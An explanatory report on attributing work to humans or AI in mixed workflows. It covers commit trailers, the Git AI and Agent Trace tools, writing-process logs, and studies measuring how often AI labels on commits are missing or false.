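# Tracking whether an action came from a human or an AI in mixed workflows

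## What does it mean to ask whether a human or an AI did something?

People and AI models now produce a great deal of writing and software together, and the name on the result often does not show which of them did what. The provenance of a piece of work is the history of who or what produced it, changed it and passed it on. Attribution means assigning the work, or a single action, to a particular human or AI system. The problem is especially visible in software. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives Pichai's fuller phrase, "AI-generated & approved by engineers". Generating code and approving it are different acts, and it is not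 obvious which of them makes someone the author.

Suppose a developer needs a function (a short, reusable piece of a program) that checks whether a delivery address is valid. She asks a chatbot for one, pastes the answer into her project and changes a few lines. She then has an AI agent (an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as editing files or running commands) submit the change through her account. A colleague reviews and approves it, and customers start using the function that afternoon.

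Software teams commonly keep their code in Git, which stores a project's history as a series of commits. A commit is a saved set of changes with an author name and a message. The message can end with trailers, labelled lines such as "Co-authored-by" that credit a contributor or a tool. To propose adding commits to the shared codebase, someone opens a pull request on a hosting site such as GitHub, where others can review, approve and merge it. The site logs which accounts opened and approved the request. But an account is only a login with permissions, and any person or program that has the login can act through it. LeadDev (2025) reported that GitHub's Copilot agent could already write code, make commits and open pull requests for a developer to review.

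The project's history shows the developer's name on the commit, her account on the pull request and her colleague's account on the approval. It doesn't include the chatbot unless somebody added a commit trailer naming it.

### Five questions inside "who did it?"

1. **Who had the idea?** The developer wanted an address check. The chatbot may have decided what counts as a valid address.
2. **Who produced the words or code?** Mostly the chatbot. She wrote a few lines.
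3. **Who decided to accept them?** She did when she pasted the function, and her colleague did on approving the request.
4. **Whose account carried out the action?** Hers, with an agent operating it.
5. **Who answers for the result?** That depends on people's duties and on the law of responsibility, which has a section of its own below.

Medical journals drew most of these distinctions for human authors. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the standard of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), requires an author to meet all four of its criteria: a substantial contribution to conception or data, drafting or critical revision, final approval, and agreement to be accountable. This works as long as one person can plausibly do all four. In the address case nobody does, because the chatbot drafted but cannot be accountable, and the colleague approved without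 drafting anything.

Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, uses an invented bug to separate three of the questions. While adding a feature to a university's enrolment system, a model writes an expression that divides by zero. The developer reads the change carelessly and approves it, the program crashes, and a student cannot enrol. The model produced the expression, and reviewing it doesn't change that. Who should have caught the error and who must get the student enrolled are separate questions about people's duties, which even a complete history of the code would not answer. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) similarly concludes that a record of contributions is useful for showing where AI influence entered but does not help decide who is responsible when an AI-shaped judgment causes harm.

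The question about ideas is the hardest to answer from a record. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) criticises tools that trace who wrote which span of text or code, because they start only after somebody has settled the goals. A chatbot can shape the goals too. For example, it might reject post-office boxes as addresses without the developer ever noticing the choice.

An account name can hide an AI's involvement, as in the address case, but it can also hide which person was involved. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) describes a study of a course in which 18 pairs of students had to build applications with coding agents. Students were supposed to add an "Agent" trailer to every commit naming the tool, with "none" for handwritten code and "+ manual" for generated code that a student had then edited. One pair made all ten of its commits under the identity of Codex,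 an OpenAI agent, so nobody could tell from the repository which student had been directing the work.

### People give different answers to the different questions

People's feelings of ownership, their claims of authorship and their sense of responsibility don't vary together, which suggests that "who did it?" is more than one question.

In *Whose Code Is It?*, Seo, Deldari and Mentis (2026) had each participant (30 in total, by Camargo's account) work with an AI coding assistant that offered minimal help in one condition, substantial suggestions in another and complete code in a third. Participants' sense of possessing the code fell with each increase in the AI's contribution, while their identification with it dropped sharply only when the assistant wrote all of it. They felt less responsible for the code in the two more automated conditions, although some sense of responsibility remained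 throughout. They also grew less comfortable claiming ownership in front of technical reviewers. But their willingness to describe how they had made the code, and to accept accountability for it in a production system, barely changed.

Rose, Coors and Weinmann (2026), in *Delegated Minds*, found that using generative AI lowered people's sense of ownership, and that this loss fully accounted for a fall in perceived responsibility. This is compatible with Seo and colleagues' finding, because felt responsibility fell in both experiments. In Seo and colleagues' experiment, participants' stated readiness to be held to account remained steady, and a person can have that readiness while feeling rather detached from the code. It is unknown whether the readiness would survive an actual failure, and Camargo notes that the programming studies lack the evidence needed to answer this.

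Even before the current models, people often did not credit an AI for text they felt belonged to it. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, ran two experiments in 2022 with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model of the time. In the July experiment, 30 people each posted four postcards from New York to a blog-style site. They wrote one card themselves, edited an AI draft by up to 30 words, picked one AI card out of three, and took one AI card as it came. They filled in a blank author field for each card as they uploaded it. For each type of AI card, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI. But when asked afterwards to whom each text should belong, on a scale from "me" to "AI", participants tended to assign all three AI cards to the AI, and having more say over the text made no significant difference. One participant explained the reluctance to disclose: "People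 would feel offended if they thought I couldn't be bothered".

In December the researchers gave 96 people a ready-made card and a menu of possible authors. Of these, 71 (about 74%) named the AI, compared with seven of 30 for the equivalent card in July. The experiments differed in other respects, so the menu can't explain the whole increase, but Draxler and colleagues think that seeing the option made people more likely to choose it. When the same 96 people believed a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written the card, 79 credited Sasha. The paper emphasizes this difference, though by these counts it is only eight people. The more useful result for attribution is that people's sense that the text belonged to the AI correlated only weakly (0.24) with their naming the AI as author. The stakes were low, since the postcards described imaginary trips, and in 2022 few people had any habits about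 crediting a chatbot.

The students in the course run with agents show the same split in more consequential work. Pinto and colleagues surveyed 33 of them. The median student took credit for 50% of the ideas and 20% of the code. Just over half (52%) felt responsible for defects, while 55% said they could not modify the code without the agent. Six of the 17 students who felt responsible also said they could not modify the code without it. The share of the code that students claimed was unrelated to the trailers on their commits (a correlation of 0.02, among the 15 students whose commits allowed the comparison). One student claimed 55% of the code because the ideas and structure had existed before the agent started, yet none of that student's 46 commits declared any handwritten or hand-edited code. The student had been asked who produced the code but answered in terms of who had the idea. Surveys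 and disclosure forms are likely to collect many answers that mix up these two questions.

Users may hold both themselves and an AI tool responsible for the same thing. *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant* (2024) reports on users of an IBM coding assistant. Of those who responded, 89.2% felt responsible for keeping copyrighted material out of their source code, and 96.2% felt that the assistant had this responsibility. Software cannot be held accountable, so the second figure presumably reflects expectations of the company that makes it.

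### Why a yes-or-no label is too coarse

Most disclosure rules cover only whether AI was involved, so a spelling check and a full draft can get the same label. *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) argues that a label such as "AI-assisted" obscures work done in many steps, especially when agents take hundreds of actions and the team accepts only some of them.

*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) replaces the single label with six scales. An author can rate a whole document, a section, a paragraph or a fragment of code. The last column of the table gives Xexéo's ratings for the paper itself, which a person and a chatbot wrote together.

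| Scale | What it describes | Lowest level | Highest level | The article's own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Changes to an existing version | F0: none | F4: global restructuring | F4 |
| Generation | How the text came into being | G0: fully human-authored | G5: structured multi-step pipeline | G4: iterative conversation |
| Evaluation | How thoroughly anyone checked it | E0: no revision | E4: multi-stage or independent validation | E3: full human review |
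| Intent | What the author used AI for | I0: no AI use, or unspecified | I4: conceptual support | I4 |
| Control | Who directed the process | C0: fully human-controlled | C4: largely autonomous pipeline | C2: guided interaction |
| Traceability | Whether others can reconstruct the process | T0: no record | T4: independently verifiable | T2 or T3 |

On these scales, the address function would rate about G2 (generated from a simple prompt) and C3 (mostly the AI's production, with a human selecting or approving). If the developer had written the function herself and asked the chatbot only to fix the spelling in her comments, the ratings would be G0 and C1, but both cases would get the same yes-or-no label.

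The scheme has no scale for whose account acted, and it handles responsibility with a standard sentence declaring that the human author remains responsible. Xexéo acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether different people would choose the same levels for the same work. The article itself is a discouraging first trial, because Xexéo rates its traceability T2 in one passage and T3 in another. Xexéo also claims full human review, which the scheme defines as a person reviewing the entire segment, but describes a review of the article's structure and main claims. If the scheme's designer has trouble rating one document, a busy developer filling in a form for every commit will probably do worse.

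### Two ways to get it wrong

Missed AI work is work that an AI did but that the record attributes to a human. A false AI label attributes a human's work to an AI.

Missed AI work mostly hurts the people who rely on the record. Readers may misjudge where a claim came from and how far to trust it, as Xexéo points out, and a teacher may grade work that no longer shows what the student learned. It also defeats any author-dependent rule, meaning one whose requirements or permissions depend on whether a human or an AI did the work. If the developer's company requires a second reviewer for AI-written code, the address function gets only one. The person who used the AI can suffer too. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who finds a mistake the AI made, remembers it as their own, and thinks less of their expertise.

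When work is falsely labeled as AI-made, the first person harmed is whoever did it, because they lose credit. This happened in spring 2026 to users of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that a setting that added the trailer "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commits was off by default in March, and that Microsoft switched it on for everyone on April 16. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft caught sneaking "Co-Authored-by Copilot" into VS Code commits*, the trailer appeared even on commits by developers who had disabled the AI features. The Microsoft developer behind the change admitted the mistake, and TechRadar reported that the company reversed it in version 1.119. The coverage names nobody who was dismissed, but the fear in Windows Central's headline is reasonable where a manager counts trailers to measure each person's contribution.

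Which error matters more depends on the use. Human work wrongly labeled as AI is the greater concern for a university deciding a misconduct case, while undetected AI code is the greater concern for a team that gives such code extra security checks.

### Where the evidence comes from

Some evidence is a record that people or tools make at the time, such as a saved chat session, a trailer, a hosting site's account log, or an edit log, in which the editing program notes each insertion. Other evidence is in the work itself. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that someone with a secret key can detect. Content Credentials are cryptographically signed metadata, under a standard called C2PA, stating how a file was made and edited. Where neither kind of evidence exists, people can only infer afterwards whether a human or an AI did the work, from its style or from what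 people remember.

GitHub's log can show that the developer's account opened the pull request and that her colleague's account approved it, but it contains nothing about the chatbot. If the chatbot watermarked the code and the watermark survived the developer's edits, it would be evidence of who produced the code, but not of who accepted it. None of this evidence can establish who is accountable for the function.

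An author's own declaration is stronger evidence when they write it during the work than when they write it later from memory. Zindulka and colleagues tested how well people remember. They had 184 people come up with short solutions to problems and then write a sentence about each, with a chatbot available for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, the participants saw their sentences again and, for those they remembered working on, chose whether the idea had been their own or had come with AI support. They identified the source of the idea correctly an estimated 92.4% of the time when they had done everything themselves, 79.3% when the AI had helped with both steps, and 64.0% when the idea was theirs and the AI had helped with the sentence. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence themselves, they were right an estimated 37.7% of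 the time, which is worse than guessing, because they usually claimed the AI's idea as their own. They also overrated their accuracy on ideas by 12%. A court may ask a lawyer months after a filing to specify which parts of it an AI generated.

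## Can the editing tool record who wrote each line?

People misremember which work was their own after about a week, so the obvious remedy is to have the software record who wrote what as they work. Some developers want this for their own use. Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo (2026), in *Choose Your Own Adventure*, interviewed eight developers who program with AI assistants and found that they had trouble telling the assistant's code from their own. One wanted a tool that would mark which sections were handwritten and which prompts had produced the rest. Another tried to commit after every change by the model, but found this annoying and often forgot. A third disliked having AI code mixed in with uncommitted work, but when reviewing other people's code didn't care about its source as long as it worked and looked good.

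Git AI is an open-source extension to Git that keeps such notes automatically. Aidan Cunniffe started it because he was curious how much of the code came from AI. The dashboards of two coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, counted the lines their agents inserted. In the version 1.0 announcement, published on Git AI's blog on 8 November 2025, Cunniffe recalls that those counts never came close to the number of lines GitHub recorded for the same period. An agent may insert a line and delete it a minute later, so a useful count has to follow each line into a commit and afterward.

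### How Git AI follows a line of code

Git AI relies on hooks, which are commands that a coding agent runs automatically at fixed points in its work. Just before the agent edits a file, a hook creates a checkpoint. Git AI compares the files with their state at the previous checkpoint and, in the version 1.0 design, attributes any changes to the human. Immediately after the edit, another hook creates a checkpoint, and Git AI attributes the new changes to the agent, recording the agent's name, the model and the prompt. It does the same when an agent creates or alters files by running a command.

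A checkpoint is the difference between two states of the files, and Git AI works out the author largely from when the change happened. This could go wrong if a developer saves her own edit while an agent is running a long command. Her lines would then be part of the difference between the "before" and "after" states, and the comparison alone could not separate them from the agent's.

The checkpoints stay on the developer's machine until she commits. Git AI then condenses them into an authorship log, which lists the lines each agent session wrote in each file. In the documentation's example, one session wrote lines 1–8 and 10–21 of a file and another wrote lines 9 and 22–30. The log also records each session's agent and model, the human who was using it, and a link to the full conversation. Git AI attaches the log to the commit as a Git note, an annotation that, unlike a trailer, doesn't change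 the commit message.

To trace a line's origin months later, Git AI runs Git's "blame" command, which finds the commit that last changed each line. It then looks up that commit's log and checks whether the line's number in that commit falls inside one of the AI ranges.

Attributions are harder to preserve when developers rewrite a project's history, which they often do. A rebase replays a series of commits on top of a newer version of the project, and a squash combines several commits into one. Both create new commits with new identifiers. A note is tied to the old commit's identifier, so it doesn't carry over automatically. After a rebase, Git AI takes the attributions from the end of the old branch, goes through the new commits in order, matches the lines each one adds against those attributions, and writes new notes. After a squash, it merges the old logs into one. This typically takes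 5 to 100 milliseconds.

### Where the record breaks

Git AI publishes a table of what it can and cannot track. If someone renames a file with Git's "move" command, the attribution does not carry over. Git AI also doesn't track bulk rewrites of a project's history, or Git's "replace" command, which substitutes one stored object for another. When an agent runs commands that change files in several repositories, Git AI attributes those changes only if the agent runs each command inside the repository concerned. Many teams squash or rebase by pressing a button on GitHub or a similar site, and to keep the attributions they have to add Git AI's automation to their build system or use its version for teams.

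The faults reported in Git AI's monthly change notes are more worrying than a published gap, because users had no warning and couldn't plan around them. *Attribution coverage and better prompt telemetry*, the change notes for April 2026, reports a fix for lines between AI edits, which the software had been crediting to the human. According to Git AI's *Improved Attribution and Harness Engineering* (2026), several teams had found that squashes, rebases and pull requests from copies of a project were dropping or misattributing notes. Git AI's *Usage, Analyze (beta), and More Durable Attribution* (2026) reports that the software silently stopped tracking some edits by GitHub's Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor after each changed the names or formats of its editing tools. The developers have fixed all of these faults and now test the software on random sequences of history rewrites.

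Most of these faults cause AI work to be missed, since a line that loses its AI label looks like any other unlabeled line. A company whose recorded AI share dropped that spring could not have known from the figures alone whether its staff were writing more code by hand or Cursor had added a new editing tool.

Git AI has the same weakness because it relies on each agent to report its own edits, and a chatbot in a browser window doesn't do this. It doesn't try to recognise AI code by its style, an approach its documentation calls an "anti-pattern". Git AI's *Add your agent* instructs the makers of an unsupported agent to call the checkpoint command after every edit, passing along the agent's name, the model and the conversation. This avoids the guesswork of detectors, and the reports are good evidence where they arrive.

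Git AI also has a possible conflict of interest, because companies use it to compare the agents of competing vendors and one of those vendors, OpenAI, now owns it. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), citing the technology site The New Stack, reported on 13 September 2026 that OpenAI had hired Git AI's founders to help prove the return on investment of its agent Codex. Git AI's website now describes the project as part of OpenAI. Because the software is open source, outsiders can at least inspect how it counts.

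### Agent Trace, a shared format

A team using three agents would need three ways of reading their logs if every vendor kept its own kind. Cursor proposed a common format, *Agent Trace* (2026), in January of that year as a draft open for comment. It defines how to record attribution and leaves collecting and storing the data to other software. Its stated goals are that any compliant tool can read and write the data, that attribution works for whole files and single lines, that vendors can add their own fields, and that people and agents can read a record without special tools.

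A trace record has an identifier, a time and a list of files. Each file entry lists the conversations that contributed to it, and each conversation entry lists the ranges of lines it produced. One of Cursor's sample records attributes lines 42 to 67 of parser.ts, at a given commit, to the model Claude Opus 4.5 and links to the conversation. The contributor can be human, AI, mixed or unknown. "Mixed" covers both AI output that a human has edited and human code that an AI has edited, even if the edit changed only one character, so the label doesn't show which of them wrote the original.

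Cursor says the format is not meant to track legal ownership or copyright, trace which training data influenced an output, assess code quality, or require a particular interface. The format also has no standard field for who accepted the code.

A range can also include a content hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, so that a tool can recognise a block of code that has moved. Editing the text changes the hash, so the tool can no longer use it to find the block. The format doesn't specify what should happen to records after a rebase, and Cursor expects different projects to try different approaches. Two tools could therefore both follow the format and still attribute the same line differently after a rebase.

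The draft has other flaws. Its formal definition allows only two-part version numbers, such as "1.0", but the full sample records use "0.1.0", including the one headed "Minimal Valid Trace Record". That sample also omits the commit, as the definition permits, so nobody can tell which version of the file its line numbers refer to.

The format has early support. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, rated it "Assess" in April, meaning that teams should look into it, and noted support from Git AI and the coding agents Cline and OpenCode. A web page about attribution tools, also titled *Git AI*, lists Cognition, Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules among the other backers.

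### Sixty lines, twenty of them pasted

Suppose the developer from the address example has an agent write 40 lines. She rewrites six of them herself, then asks a chatbot in her browser for another 20 and pastes those in. The file now has 60 new lines, and an AI composed 54 of them.

The rule in version 1.0 attributes every change between two agent edits to the human. Git AI would therefore record 34 AI lines and 26 human ones, or a 57% AI share, when the true share was 90%.

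That result needs correcting for current versions, which classify lines more carefully. Git AI's *git-ai v1.3.0*, released in spring 2026, introduced a "Known Human" category for edits that the code editor has verified, and replaced the "mixed" part of its summary bar with "untracked". According to Git AI's *CLI Reference*, the tool now sorts every added line into one of three groups: AI, human, or unknown, which means there is no evidence either way. The sample output in Git AI's *Commit Stats* attributes 81 of 93 added lines to AI and eight to a human, and lists four as unknown.

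The *CLI Reference* has no rule for pasted text, and the general explanation of how Git AI works still has lines edited between agent runs counting as human. The likely results for the 60 lines are these:

| Lines | Who composed them | Version 1.0 | Current version, editor verifies her edits | Current version, nothing verifies them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 left as the agent wrote them | AI | AI | AI | AI |
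| 6 rewritten | Human | Human | Human | Unknown |
| 20 pasted from the chatbot | AI | Human | Human or unknown | Unknown |
| Recorded total | 54 AI, 6 human | 34 AI, 26 human | 34 AI, 6 human, 20 human or unknown | 34 AI, 26 unknown |

Git AI therefore records 34 lines as AI, and may record the other 26 as human, unknown or a mix of the two. No version records the paste as AI. "Unknown" is still a big improvement on "human", because a reviewer who sees it knows to ask where the lines came from.

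That advantage can be lost when another program reads the data. Code published on docs.rs, a documentation site for Rust software, converts Git AI's notes for a tool called TraceVault. If a commit adds a line that the note doesn't list, the code treats that line as human-written, so unknown lines would again count as human.

The six rewritten lines are less clear-cut than they look. Git AI's count of AI lines is currently equal to its count of AI lines committed "without any human edits", which implies that a line leaves the AI total once a person changes it. Had the developer only renamed a variable in each of the six lines, the record would apparently be the same, although the agent had composed nearly all of them. (Automatic formatting programs are an exception, and do not turn AI lines into human ones.)

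Git AI's version 1.0 kept the AI label when someone copied AI code from one part of a project to another, because it had a record of the original, but text pasted from a browser has no earlier record to match. Git AI can also label human work as AI. If the developer types a function into the agent's chat window and tells the agent to save it in a file, the agent reports the edit and Git AI labels the function as AI.

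### Records of how people write prose

The same problem is harder for writing tools, because most prose never passes through commits. *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) surveys attempts to solve it. Grammarly Authorship distinguishes typed, pasted and AI-assisted text within the applications it supports, and can replay the writing. Inputlog, a research program, records keystrokes and revisions. Humanly logs a writer's activity and any AI help inside its own editor, and packages the sessions into a "writing certificate". DraftMarks, another research tool, shows readers the history of individual phrases.

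The record most people already have is a document's version history, such as the one in Google Docs. It is a series of saved states, which researchers have used to study how groups write together. But if a paragraph is missing from one state and complete in the next, the two states alone do not show whether somebody typed it, pasted it or accepted it from an AI assistant.

Editors with a built-in assistant can do better, since the program that offers a suggestion can also detect when the writer accepts it. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, built one for an experiment with 176 people. The writer presses a button to ask for help, a suggestion of at most one sentence appears in light gray, and the writer accepts it or keeps typing. Accepted text turns black like the rest of the draft, so a later reader sees no difference, and only a background log could show which text the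 assistant wrote.

Such a log is valuable because writers' own impressions can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues tailored the AI's suggestions for half the participants to a sample of each person's earlier writing. These participants took about five percentage points more of their text from the AI than the others did, yet they reported a sense of ownership about 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale. If someone had asked both groups how much of the text was theirs, the group that used more AI text might well have claimed a larger share.

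Accepted suggestions are easier to track because a whole sentence arrives at once. When an agent revises a paragraph five times, it is hard to tell which version each surviving word came from. Xiao's own system, Reactant, therefore records each request separately. The writer puts an instruction beside a passage, such as "shorten this", and an AI agent carries it out. Reactant saves the exact instruction, the text before and after, and the agent's list of the words it added, deleted or transformed. It accepts the list only if applying those edits to the old text produces the new text.

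The agent's statement is necessary because the two texts alone can't show how an edit was made. Suppose an agent changes "recieved" to "received". It may have corrected the writer's word, or deleted it and generated a new one, and the before and after texts would be identical. Xiao acknowledges that the check shows only that the agent's statement fits the texts, and that this statement is still the only evidence of how one wording became another. The evidence that people can work this way is also limited to the paper's own revision history and four months of use by three colleagues.

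Reactant labels any change made outside it an "unbound interval", which could be the author's typing or a paste from anywhere. Git AI has much the same category, called "unknown". I expect any tool that tracks only its own AI to need such a category, though I can't cite a test of that.

### What a paste proves, and what typing does not

A paste event shows that a block of text entered a document from the clipboard at a certain moment, but not that an AI wrote it. The writer may have drafted it in another program, quoted a source or copied it from a colleague's email. A university that treated large pastes as AI work would mislabel the work of students who write their own drafts in another program.

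Typing is no better evidence that a person composed the text. A student can have a chatbot write an essay on a phone, then type it out on a laptop. The log will contain only human keystrokes, even though the chatbot wrote every sentence.

A full replay is somewhat stronger evidence than a label saying "typed". Someone composing a difficult paragraph will usually pause, delete half a sentence and move things around, and a person copying from a screen has little reason to do so. But a cheat who knows about the replay can add some hesitation, while an honest student who types up handwritten notes will look like a copier. For this reason a writing record seems more useful as support for someone who wants to show their work than as grounds for accusing someone whose record looks too smooth. (Detectors that try to judge the finished text have problems of their own, which come later.)

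In principle, an editing tool could partly close the gap by recording where copied text came from. It would have to monitor the browser as well as the editor, and it would still miss AI use on a phone.

### What the monitoring costs in privacy

A keystroke log can contain information that the finished document does not, such as an angry sentence or a name that the writer deleted, the hours they worked and the breaks they took. Unusual typing patterns might hint at an injury or a disability. A student who hands over the log just to answer a charge of cheating also discloses all of this.

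Git AI's developers promise in their documentation not to use keyloggers or programs that watch files for changes. This protects users, but it is also part of the reason the software cannot tell a paste from typing. The version 1.0 announcement also ruled out a background daemon, a program that runs continuously out of sight, but Git AI had one by April 2026, and the current promise no longer mentions it. By June, an extension for Microsoft's Visual Studio was attributing human edits as well as AI ones. These changes make sense, because when no agent has reported a line, a tool needs some evidence of what the human did before it can label the line human rather than unknown.

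Records of AI use can be intrusive even without keystrokes, because they include what people asked. Git AI links each AI-written line to the conversation behind it. It scans and redacts these conversations before storing them, and keeps them out of the shared repository. But companies can collect them on a central server, so a developer who asks an agent an embarrassingly basic question may be leaving a record of it for her employer. The version for teams can also trace an incident back to the AI session that caused it. In July 2026 Git AI added a trial command that lets a coding agent pull up the sessions behind a statistic and "grade transcripts at scale".

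## How reliable are the AI labels on software changes?

A project that keeps no line-by-line log may still have AI labels on its commits. The labels are easy to add, and anyone with a copy of the project can search for them, so researchers count them to estimate how much open-source code AI agents write. But users and vendors decide which commits get a label, and a merge can remove it.

### How a label gets onto a commit

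Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents and sorted them into four kinds. Some agents, such as Devin, commit under their own accounts. Others leave text in the commit message, often a co-author trailer. Users of the coding tool Aider commit under their own names with "(aider)" added. The fourth kind is a configuration file such as CLAUDE.md, which contains instructions for an agent. It shows that somebody set the project up for an agent, but it doesn't label any particular commit.

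The author's name and email address are weak evidence, because Git takes them from settings on the computer and doesn't check them. *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (Tietze, 2025) gives settings that list "Claude Code", with an Anthropic email address, as the author of whatever Anthropic's coding agent commits. A person could enter the same name and address on a computer with no AI on it.

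Whether a commit has an AI trailer depends on the vendor's default and on whether the user changes it. According to a guide that the website VelvetShark updated in November 2026, Claude Code adds a trailer naming the model unless the user turns it off with one line in a settings file. The guide suggests reasons to turn it off, such as an employer's rules on contributions or not wanting an AI to appear in one's public record.

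OpenAI chose the opposite default for Codex. *Config basics* lists commits and trailers by Codex as an experimental feature that is off unless the user enables it. Users who enable it can also change the wording. The example in *Sample Configuration* replaces Codex's name with "Jane Doe", so a label meant to credit an AI can name a human. Some projects have their own conventions, such as the Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" tag, which a search for co-authors would miss.

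Developers on the same team can easily have different settings. According to Anthropic's documentation, a personal settings file applies to every project on one developer's machine but doesn't affect teammates, and a project's settings file reaches teammates only after somebody commits it. If two developers both use AI but only one has turned the trailer off, that developer's commits will look as if they were written by hand.

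### What a squash merge does to the label

A correct label can still be lost when commits are squashed in a merge. The resulting commit has only one author field and one message, so a trailer from an earlier commit is kept only if the person or program writing the new message copies it over.

Khosravani and Mockus searched commits up to October 2025 and found only 843 by Codex, although AIDev, another group's dataset of pull requests, contains 814,522 by Codex from December 2024 to July 2025. The pattern is reversed for Claude Code, with 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. Khosravani and Mockus think the mismatch arises because Codex's work arrives through squash merges that erase its label, whereas Claude Code commits directly.

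Squashing probably explains some of the gap, but the search may explain some too. For Codex, it accepted only the phrases "Generated by Codex" and "codex-cli", and the trailer in OpenAI's documentation contains neither. Labels can also survive squashing, and Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, include surviving labels in the evidence they look for. Khosravani and Mockus did not measure how often a squash drops a label, so the size of this loss is unknown.

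### A project in which AI made every commit

Measuring how much AI work the labels miss requires a project where the true amount is known. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes one. MIP\* = RE is a theorem about what a referee can verify by questioning two provers who share quantum entanglement. AI agents translated a central part of its proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The agents wrote all 126,367 lines and made every commit. Humans set objectives, decided what to do when the published proof and the Lean version disagreed, and checked the final statements.

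Perfect labels would therefore have marked all 2,778 commits as AI work. Lu and colleagues' audit found this instead:

| How Git recorded the commit | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under an account named after an agent | 464 | 16.7% |
| Under a human's account, with an agent as co-author | 324 | 11.7% |
| Under a human's account, with no agent marker | 1,990 | 71.6% |
| Total | 2,778 | 100% |

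Of all the commits, 2,314 (83.3%) were made under human accounts, and only 788 (28.4%) had any AI label. A researcher who counted only the commits made under agents' accounts would have found about one in six.

This happened because, early in the project, the agents ran in terminals on the researchers' own computers, where Git already had a name and email address on file. Git put those on the agents' commits, and the agents added no trailers. The team set up separate identities and trailers only later. Outside Git, agents also posted 782 of the 790 replies in the project's line-by-line review threads under the researchers' GitHub accounts.

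This is a single project, and a team that configured its agents on the first day might have labeled nearly everything. The true figure of 100% also rests on the researchers' own statement, though they had little reason to invent an audit that makes their records look poor. The case is still worrying because nobody was trying to hide anything and the researchers wanted to keep a full development record.

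A missing label can also affect how a project runs. Lu and colleagues used agents that automatically repaired failed pull requests and put a marker such as "[claude-review-fix]" in each repair commit's subject line. After five marked commits in a row, the automation stopped and left the problem to humans. Any unmarked commit reset the count to zero, including one by another agent working under a researcher's name.

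### When VS Code credited Copilot with human work

Microsoft's mistake with VS Code in spring 2026, described earlier, put AI labels on commits that humans had written. According to It's FOSS's *Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot as a Git Co-Author*, a product manager proposed changing the setting's default from "off" to "all", and a colleague approved the change without a release note. "All", the broadest option, credited Copilot if the developer had used AI in any way, even to complete part of a line.

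A bug caused the credits for work done entirely without Copilot. Developers couldn't catch them in time because VS Code added the trailer after they had finished editing the message. One developer threw away Copilot's draft commit message, wrote a new one, and still found Copilot listed as co-author. Windows Central reports that testers had caught the bug before release and that Microsoft shipped it anyway. It also quotes a user who feared appearing to use an AI tool that their employer had not approved.

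The default may have differed between users. When heise online's *WTF* tested version 1.118 on a Mac, the setting was "chatAndAgent", which is supposed to limit the credit to help from the chatbot or an agent. A reader therefore can't tell from the commit alone whether a Copilot trailer from those weeks means that an agent wrote the whole commit, that Copilot completed one line, or that the developer used no AI.

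Microsoft fixed the bug when it reversed the change, but this didn't correct commits that already had the trailer. Removing the trailer means rewriting the project's history, which teams avoid when other people have copies. Many of the false labels are therefore probably still there. The press reports give no count of them.

Teams can also create false labels on purpose, with good intentions. In *Codex CLI Commit Attribution*, Vaughan (2026) offers a short script that adds the Codex trailer to every commit. He recommends it for audit trails in regulated industries, while acknowledging that it ignores where the code came from. An auditor would find Codex credited even on commits that a developer wrote without help.

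Some errors arise only when someone counts the labels. Segal and colleagues looked for AI labels on the commits that fix publicly reported security flaws. Their search linked agents to 498 security advisories, but they discarded 29 of these because a human's name matched the name of a tool. Claude, for example, is also a first name. The commits in these 29 cases were correctly attributed to humans, but a less careful count would have included them as AI work.

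### What the large counts measure

Khosravani and Mockus's census covers three snapshots of public code, from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. In the October 2025 snapshot, searching the author field for Claude Code's email address found 28,154 commits. Adding commits whose messages credited Claude Code brought the total to 850,157, so searching the author field alone found only 3.3% of them.

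The researchers checked 495 search results by hand. Every sampled commit from an agent's own account was genuine. Of the sampled commits flagged by a label in the commit message, 75% were really AI work in the October 2025 snapshot and 90.5% in the April 2026 one. These figures combine several agents, so they may not hold for Claude Code alone. But even if a quarter of Claude Code's 850,157 commits were mislabeled, about 640,000 would remain, more than 20 times as many as the email search found.

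However, the checkers relied on the commit message and the project's address. They could tell when "Claude" was a developer's name, but a Copilot trailer that VS Code had added to human work would have looked genuine. The precision calculated from their checks therefore shows how often the search found a real label, but is only weak evidence that the label was true.

The census also gives some indication of how much AI work is unlabeled. In the December 2024 snapshot, 92,276 projects had a configuration file for GitHub Copilot, but fewer than 0.5% of commits had a trace of Copilot. In the same snapshot, 28,909 projects had Cursor files, but no commits were labeled as Cursor's. In the April 2026 snapshot, 21,078 projects had a configuration file for Claude, and 63.6% of these had at least one commit labeled as Claude's. In the rest, people may have used Claude without a label or never used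 it.

A small mistake in a search can also greatly change the count. Khosravani and Mockus's first search for the coding tool Replit found four commits in the October 2025 snapshot. After they corrected the search phrase to include Replit's own trailer, they found 312,705.

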